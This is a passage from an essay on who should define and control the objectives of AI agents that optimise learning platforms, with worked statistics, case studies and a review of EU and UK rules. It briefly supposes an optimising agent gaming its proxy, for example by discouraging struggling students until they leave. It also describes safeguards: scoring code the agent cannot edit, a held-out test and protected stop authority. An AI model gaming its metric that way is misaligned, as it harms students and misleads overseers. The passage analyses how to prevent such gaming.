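Nathan and colleagues may make a similar mistake themselves. They cite a study of six English teachers, all strong in their subject, who chose books for an imaginary ninth-grade class. The three with formal teacher training chose mostly fiction for teenagers (78%), while the other three chose mostly literary classics (72%). Nathan and colleagues treat the preference for classics as another expert blind spot. There is good reason to avoid classics if they put students off reading. But a parent might want every child to read Shakespeare even at some loss of enthusiasm, and teaching expertise does not make that preference wrong.

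Students have the most direct claim to define success, since they spend the time and live with the results. An adult who pays for a course to pass a licensing exam should be able to choose that goal, and a platform that quietly trained persistence instead would be doing something the student had not asked for. Children have a weaker claim to decide alone, because they may not know what they will need later. They can still say when a platform makes them dread maths, which its owners may not have thought to measure. Teachers cannot simply speak for students. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, teachers did not rate the comments that students liked significantly higher than the ones students disliked.

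Parents are responsible for their children and often know about worries or ambitions that a school does not. However, each parent's authority covers only their own child, and a platform usually has one objective for everyone. Software could let each family choose how to weight the goals, but that would be awkward for a teacher with 30 pupils who are supposed to be learning the same thing.

Teachers know what the next course requires and can see what a new target pushes out of the timetable. They also have their own interests, including the standing of their subject and how their results look. Elected bodies pay for state schools and answer to everybody, including people without children, so they have the best claim to settle disputes that affect all schools. But they are far from the classroom, and an approaching election gives them a reason to prefer scores that rise quickly.

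For compulsory schooling, it seems reasonable for elected bodies to set the broad aims, for teachers to decide priorities within them, and for parents and students to have a way to object. Adult learners should mostly define success for themselves. The company that runs the platform has no comparable claim to define it, but may end up doing so because an engineer has to put some number in the formula.

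Assessment specialists cannot leave value judgements entirely to other people, because measuring persistence requires deciding what counts as persistence. Someone has to decide whether a student who abandons a hopeless problem after 20 minutes has shown poor persistence or good judgement. Whoever chooses the weights should therefore look at the tasks and some scored examples, as well as the name of the scale.

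### Could engineers manage with good outcome data?

| Decision | Knowledge it needs | What outcome data can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| How much algebra matters compared with persistence | The aims of students, parents, teachers and the public | How much of one students lose by gaining the other |
| What counts as knowing algebra | The subject and how students learn it | Which skills tend to occur together |
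| Which questions would reveal that knowledge | Assessment, with help from teachers | Which questions predict later success |
| Which hints and lessons work | Enough teaching knowledge to suggest good options | Most of the answer |
| Whether the measure still works as a target | Assessment and optimisation | Whether gains also appear on a separate measure |

Engineers could do much of the work on hints and lessons without expert predictions. By counting correct answers, they would have learned that students found equations harder than story problems, which most of the teachers and researchers did not expect. The Taipei researchers also raised exam scores, although none of them came from education.

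The history of AI might justify further doubt about experts. In *We were measuring production difficulty, not learning*, Rowe recalls computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 essay about researchers who spent decades building human knowledge into chess programs and speech recognisers, before simpler methods with more computing power overtook them. Rowe thinks university assessment experts have made a comparable mistake. They refined essay questions and marking schemes, assuming that students needed understanding to produce a good essay, but their detailed instructions also made excellent chatbot prompts.

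Rowe's criticism of unsupervised essays is fair, but he goes too far in dismissing supervised exams. They may test too little of what matters, but they show what a student can do without a chatbot. The comparison with chess is also limited. Chess programs could do without grandmasters' advice on strategy because the rules already defined a win. A platform has no such rule for understanding fractions, and outcome data can be "good" only if somebody has already found a sound way to measure that understanding.

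Engineers can sometimes use a test that specialists have already built. If adults want to pass an established exam, and it tests the skills they actually need, a team could use the results as its outcome data without hiring a teacher or a psychometrician. The team would still depend on the specialists who wrote the exam and keep replacing its questions. For a new course with no trusted exam, the team would have to write its own test. Collecting more answers would not fix a flawed test, such as a decimals quiz that students can pass by always choosing the longer number.

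## How can assessment specialists be given control of the objective?

A specialist who recommends a success criterion has little control over it if an engineer can later change the formula. Karpathy's autoresearch program keeps its scoring code in a file that the AI agent may not edit. A learning platform can apply the same restriction to its staff, so that only named people can change how it measures learning. The platform also needs a test the agent never sees, limits on what the agent may change, and someone with the authority to stop the agent.

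### One hundred changes to an algebra platform

Suppose a large platform teaches algebra to secondary students, and its owners want an AI agent to improve a two-week unit on linear equations. The agent may test 100 changes to the hints, worked examples and order of exercises. Before it starts, the people involved divide up the decisions.

| Decision | Choice in this example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
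| Claim about learning | Six weeks after the unit, students can solve equations with the unknown on both sides, without help | Maths teachers and schools, with a specialist checking that the claim is testable |
| Fast proxy for the agent | First-try success on six new questions, without hints, at least two days after practice | Assessment specialist, with engineers advising on what the software can record |
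| Held-out measure | A supervised 20-question paper test six weeks after the unit | Assessment specialist, with maths teachers writing and reviewing questions |
| Limits on the agent | No answers before a student has tried, no edits to the proxy questions, and at most 10% more study time | Teachers and schools, with engineers enforcing the limits in software |
| Stopping the run | An agreed warning sign or another serious concern | The specialist or the lead teacher, each acting alone |

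The claim a test is meant to support determines which questions belong in it. A student can solve 5x + 3 = 2x + 18 by trying whole numbers until 5 works. Few students would solve 7x − 4 = 2x + 9 that way, because x is 2.6. If teachers want students to learn a general method, the test needs equations whose solutions are hard to guess.

The specialist should test the proxy before the run begins. The team could use it to score a lesson that already works well and a deliberately bad change, such as a hint that reveals the answer. If the proxy favours the bad change, the specialist can replace the proxy before the agent can exploit it.

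The paper test stays off the platform, and the agent never receives its results, not even averages. The engineers should not see them during the run either. If they kept adjusting the agent until the paper scores rose, they would be optimising for the held-out test by hand.

The power to stop the run also needs protection. Engineers can halt it for technical faults, but if the specialist or lead teacher stops it, only that person or the schools can let it restart. The group should agree on warning signs beforehand, such as a fall of two percentage points in the share of students who finish the unit. Otherwise, people who want the run to continue can argue that a bad result is not bad enough.

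### How many students does a comparison need?

The team wants to detect gains of 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 54th. It also wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size if it exists. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of students in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

Here d is the gain in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between a pre-test and the outcome. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Without a pre-test, r is 0 and each group needs about 1,570 students. If a pre-test correlates 0.7 with the outcome, about 800 per group are enough, because the earlier scores explain 49% of the variation in the outcome between students.

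Real trials often need more students than the formula gives, because it assumes that the software randomly assigns individual students. If every student in a class of 25 has to use the same version, and 10% of the remaining variation lies between classes, the team must multiply the group size by 1 + (24 × 0.1), or 3.4. Each group then needs about 2,700 students in 109 classes.

A short quiz also makes real gains harder to detect. If the six proxy questions have a reliability of 0.6, a true gain of 0.1 appears as about 0.077, and the figure of 1,570 rises to about 2,600.

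### Why the winning change needs fresh students

Suppose that none of the agent's 100 changes has any effect. The agent compares each one with a separate group using the current version, with 800 students per group and the same pre-test. Chance alone then produces differences with a standard error (a typical size) of:

√(2 × 0.51 / 800) = 0.036

The highest of 100 independent chance results is on average about 2.5 standard errors above zero. The best-looking of 100 useless changes will therefore appear about 0.09 standard deviations better than the current version, which is nearly the gain the team hoped to find. There is also a 92% chance that at least one of the 100 will look better by a statistically significant margin.

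Picking the highest result exaggerates real gains as well. If the true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of the 100 will typically appear to be worth about 0.12. Its expected true gain is:

0.12 × 0.03² / (0.03² + 0.036²) = 0.05

The team should therefore test the most promising changes again on students who took no part in the first round. A useless change that did well in the first round by luck has only a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better in the second. If the team tests five such changes separately, the chance that at least one passes is 12%.

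Fresh students correct for luck, but they do not correct for a poor proxy, so the confirming trial should use the delayed paper test.

Testing finalists one at a time takes about 3,200 students per group to detect a gain of 0.05. The team could instead combine the top five changes into one new version and compare it with the current version. Under the same assumption about true effects, those five changes would produce an average gain of about 0.04 each. Their gains would total 0.2 if they added up fully, and groups of 800 would give an 80% chance of detecting half of that. The team would learn whether the new version taught students more overall, but not which changes had helped, and a harmful change could go unnoticed.

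The first round still needs the most students. Its 100 comparisons, each of 800 students against 800 others, require 160,000. If the agent tests ten changes at a time against a shared comparison group, the total falls to 88,000, but an unusually weak comparison group would make all ten changes look good.

### Turning design rules into checks

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz drew nine design rules from their experiment, in which training a tutor on a teaching metric produced repetitive lessons. They wrote the rules for benchmarks, but most would also work as checks on the algebra platform.

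| Design rule | Check on the algebra platform |
|---|---|
| Publish what a perfect score looks like | Describe the unit that would maximise the proxy, and ask teachers whether they would want it |
| Report diagnostics kept out of the score | Show completion rates, study time and the share of hints that reveal answers next to the proxy |
| Evaluate the whole sequence | Check whether help decreases as students improve |
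| Measure adaptation as a difference | Give the tutor two student records that differ in one error, and see whether its help changes |
| Test whether the system can recognise what it should adapt to | Ask it to identify each student's error before it chooses any help |
| Compare results with random choices | Report how much better the chosen hints do than hints picked at random |
| Show raters work of varied quality | Mix deliberately poor lessons into the sample that teachers judge |

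Describing a perfect score can reveal problems in a proxy that looks sensible. Suppose 80 students get 70% of the proxy questions right on average, and another 20, who are struggling, get 20% right. The overall average is 60%. An agent could raise it to 70% by discouraging the struggling students so much that they stop using the platform. The specialist can prevent this by scoring missed quizzes as zero, and can report completion rates so that everyone sees who is leaving.

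The educators in the original experiment did not agree about which of the first plans were better. Even once some plans were clearly worse, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, reached only 0.27. A platform that asked teachers to rate its lessons would therefore need several teachers per lesson and should not treat small differences in ratings as meaningful.

Some of the rules conflict. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend including variation and the gradual withdrawal of help in the score, and also reporting diagnostics that do not count towards it. A platform cannot use the same measurement for both purposes. If the agent earned points for withdrawing help, it might do so before students were ready, and less help would no longer be independent evidence of good teaching. The specialist has to choose which measures to reward and which to keep only as diagnostics.

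The rules also come from one experiment, in which neither attempt to repair the metric fully worked, and nobody has shown that a metric following the rules is safe to optimise. The checks can expose a bad target with little effort before any student uses the new lessons, but a metric that passes them still needs the delayed test.

### VeriMath: software drafts and teachers approve

Two projects from 2026 show how software and teachers can share the work of writing and marking questions. *VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-writing system that draws on 4,555 questions from Vietnamese Grade 12 national and practice exams, which maths teachers had labelled by format and difficulty. When the system receives a request for a question on a particular topic, it finds labelled examples at the same level and prompts a language model to write a new question. The same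 model, with different instructions, then checks the draft. The system accepts a draft only if it passes three checks in a row, and allows up to three repairs.

The researchers made 50 requests to each of two small open models. Each model produced accepted drafts for 47 of its 50 requests (94%). Maths educators then reviewed questions without knowing which model had written them. A question passed if they judged it correct and on the right topic, and rated both its difficulty and its clarity at least 4 out of 5.

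| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the software | 47 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Judged mathematically correct by educators | 95.5% | 93.6% |
| Judged to match the topic | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| Ready for use | 25 of 44 | 22 of 39 |

Most of the gap between 94% and roughly 56% therefore came from difficulty and presentation, although the most common specific complaint was an invalid problem statement, which accounted for 14 of the 32 recorded flags. Stronger models might narrow the gap, but problems would still have to suit a particular group of students, and a check that solves the equation does not test for that.

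The reviewers needed help too, because both missed an error in one of the published questions. It asks for the plane that contains a given point and line. Option A is 5x − 2y − 3z = 0 and option C is −5x + 2y + 3z = 0. Multiplying either equation by −1 gives the other, so they describe the same plane and the question has two right answers. Both reviewers rated it mathematically correct but rejected it for poor clarity, and one noted that the solution did not present the vector product the way high schools normally teach it. A computer algebra program could have found the duplicate answer, but it would not have detected the problem with the presentation. Nguyen and colleagues plan to add checks for unique answers.

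Assessment work also remains after teachers approve the questions. The difficulty labels are teachers' judgements, and no students answered the new questions, so nobody knows how hard the questions are in practice or whether they distinguish students who understand from those who do not. The study also did not compare the drafts with questions written by teachers. Nguyen and colleagues recommend the system for practice material and drafts, with a teacher deciding what to use.

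### Exam marking in New South Wales

*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* describes the New South Wales project, in which researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, worked on marking with the website Studitory. More than 5,700 students preparing for the state's Higher School Certificate are registered on the site, which marks practice answers and gives feedback but has no role in official results.

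The researchers visited schools and tutoring centres to see how teachers interpret questions and award marks. They also collected the official documents that markers rely on, including the syllabus, descriptions of each performance band, and a glossary that defines verbs such as "analyse" and "explain". The software then handles each question in stages:

1. It finds the parts of the syllabus that the question covers and checks that they fit together.
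2. It uses these, the question's main verb and the maximum mark to write marking criteria.
3. It divides the criteria into levels of performance and checks them against official marking principles, such as accepting alternative correct methods.
4. It marks the student's answer and writes feedback.

The curriculum authority and teachers supply the standard, and the software applies it to individual questions. This gives experts more influence than asking them to rate a finished system, because their decisions shape every mark. The software also records which documents it used, so a teacher who disagrees with a mark can trace the reason.

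Some of what teachers know was harder to write down, including how much evidence of understanding is enough. In one of the paper's examples, the density of specialist terms in a paragraph can suggest how well a student understands a concept. A rule based on that density could reward vocabulary regardless of content, as some automated essay scorers did.

The paper reports no figures for marking accuracy or learning, so it is evidence that the division of labour is feasible, but not that it works better than a simpler system. Another case in the same paper suggests that the people who set the standard should be able to revise it. CSIRO built a model to predict which local councils were in financial trouble, and its errors revealed that auditors had been confusing short-term cash shortages with long-term problems. The auditors rewrote their criteria, and the next model's predictions matched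 the auditors' judgements more closely. This does not prove that the new criteria were better, but the auditors could at least see what they had changed. The algebra team should likewise keep dated versions of its objective and avoid comparing scores from before and after a revision.

### What does EU law require?

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. In education, this category includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, even when a school uses the results to steer students' learning. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the date the requirements take effect. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the delay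 partly to late technical standards. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards meant to help suppliers comply, and it covers quality management.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the category narrowly. They distinguish summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps students improve as they go. Only systems that contribute to summative evaluation count as evaluating learning outcomes. The algebra platform's status would therefore depend on how schools use it.

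| Use of the platform | Treatment under the Act and the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Adjusting difficulty and giving feedback during lessons | Not high-risk |
| Producing unit reports that teachers use to set final grades | High-risk |
| Deciding which course a student may enter | High-risk |
| Practice at home by choice, with no recognised certificate | Not high-risk |
| Inferring boredom from students' faces or voices at school | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons |

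The ban on inferring emotions took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. A company that wants to reward its agent for keeping pupils interested therefore cannot measure their interest by analysing their faces through a webcam in class.

The draft guidelines would leave out most of the optimisation problems at issue here, though they make sense if the main danger is an unfair grade. An agent could spend a year making hints less useful to hundreds of thousands of students without directly affecting a grade. The draft is also hard to reconcile with the Act's reference to steering learning. It lists personalised lessons among the uses of an evaluation, but then excludes adaptive learning systems. The guidelines are not final, and only the EU's courts can interpret the Act authoritatively.

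High-risk status would not put an assessment specialist in charge either. The Act requires suppliers to manage risks, document their systems and achieve suitable accuracy. Schools must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act does not say that these people must be competent in educational measurement. Adding a teacher to check the output does not remove the other duties, because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

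The Act also required companies and schools to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty, and they now have to take measures to support that literacy. Knowing how a language model works would not help someone notice that the longer number is always the right answer in a decimals quiz.

### English and American standards

England's Department for Education publishes product standards for generative AI in schools. The first edition, in January 2025, covered filtering harmful content, monitoring, security, data protection, intellectual property, testing and governance. It did not require suppliers to show that pupils learned or to involve an assessment specialist. The January 2026 revision added pupils' cognitive and emotional development. This is closer to learning, since an AI tutor that does all the thinking might harm a pupil's development,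 but preventing harm is a different task from measuring whether a pupil can solve an equation six weeks later.

The American testing standards, published jointly by three professional associations, come closest to requiring assessment expertise. Under the 2014 edition, only people with suitable training, credentials or experience should be responsible for using tests, and developers who use algorithms to score complex answers should document the theory and evidence behind those algorithms. However, the standards are not law, and a company may not think of its second-try success rate as a test.

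Schools could close part of this gap when they buy software. A contract could require the supplier to treat any number that an agent optimises as a test, name the person responsible for its validity, and let the school see the results of the delayed test. Larger school systems have more power than a single school to insist on such terms.

### Delay and cost

The algebra team needs the delayed test only once, so the agent can still run fast experiments even though the test results take six weeks. Engineers could object if every change had to wait that long. If the agent screens ten changes every two weeks, it finishes in 20 weeks, and the confirming trial takes another eight, so the whole process fits into a school year.

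If the new version is better, waiting also delays its benefit to students. For changes that seem safe and are easy to reverse, the platform could release the new version to most students immediately and keep a random group on the old one. The delayed test would then show whether to keep the change. A harmful change would reach most students before anyone knew, so the specialist and lead teacher should decide which changes are suitable for early release. Rewording a hint is probably suitable, but removing a topic is not.

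A specialist can also cause delays by being overcautious, or stop a run to protect a favourite test. Each stop could therefore be temporary, lasting perhaps two weeks unless the schools agree to extend it. The specialist should give a written reason that others can check against the data. Because a company can put pressure on a specialist it employs, the schools could appoint the specialist and have the company pay a fixed fee that does not depend on the results.

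The experts' work need not take long. Three versions of the 20-question test would need 60 questions. If a tool like VeriMath worked as well for school algebra as it did in Vietnam, the team would need to review about 106 drafts to get them. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on every draft, this would take about 35 hours in total. Trying the questions out on students and checking that the versions are equally hard would take more time, but the team can reuse the test for as long as its questions stay secret. Supervised testing also takes class time. If 1,600 students sit an hour-long paper, they miss a combined 1,600 hours of lessons. Schools may accept this more readily if the paper replaces an end-of-unit test they would have given anyway.

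Small platforms have too few students to test many changes. A platform with 10,000 students a year can run only six comparisons with 800 students in each group, even if it uses all of them. It cannot realistically screen 100 changes for gains of 0.1 standard deviations, so it depends more on teachers to choose the six worth trying. It could also join with other platforms, adopt an established test, or look for larger improvements, which are easier to detect.
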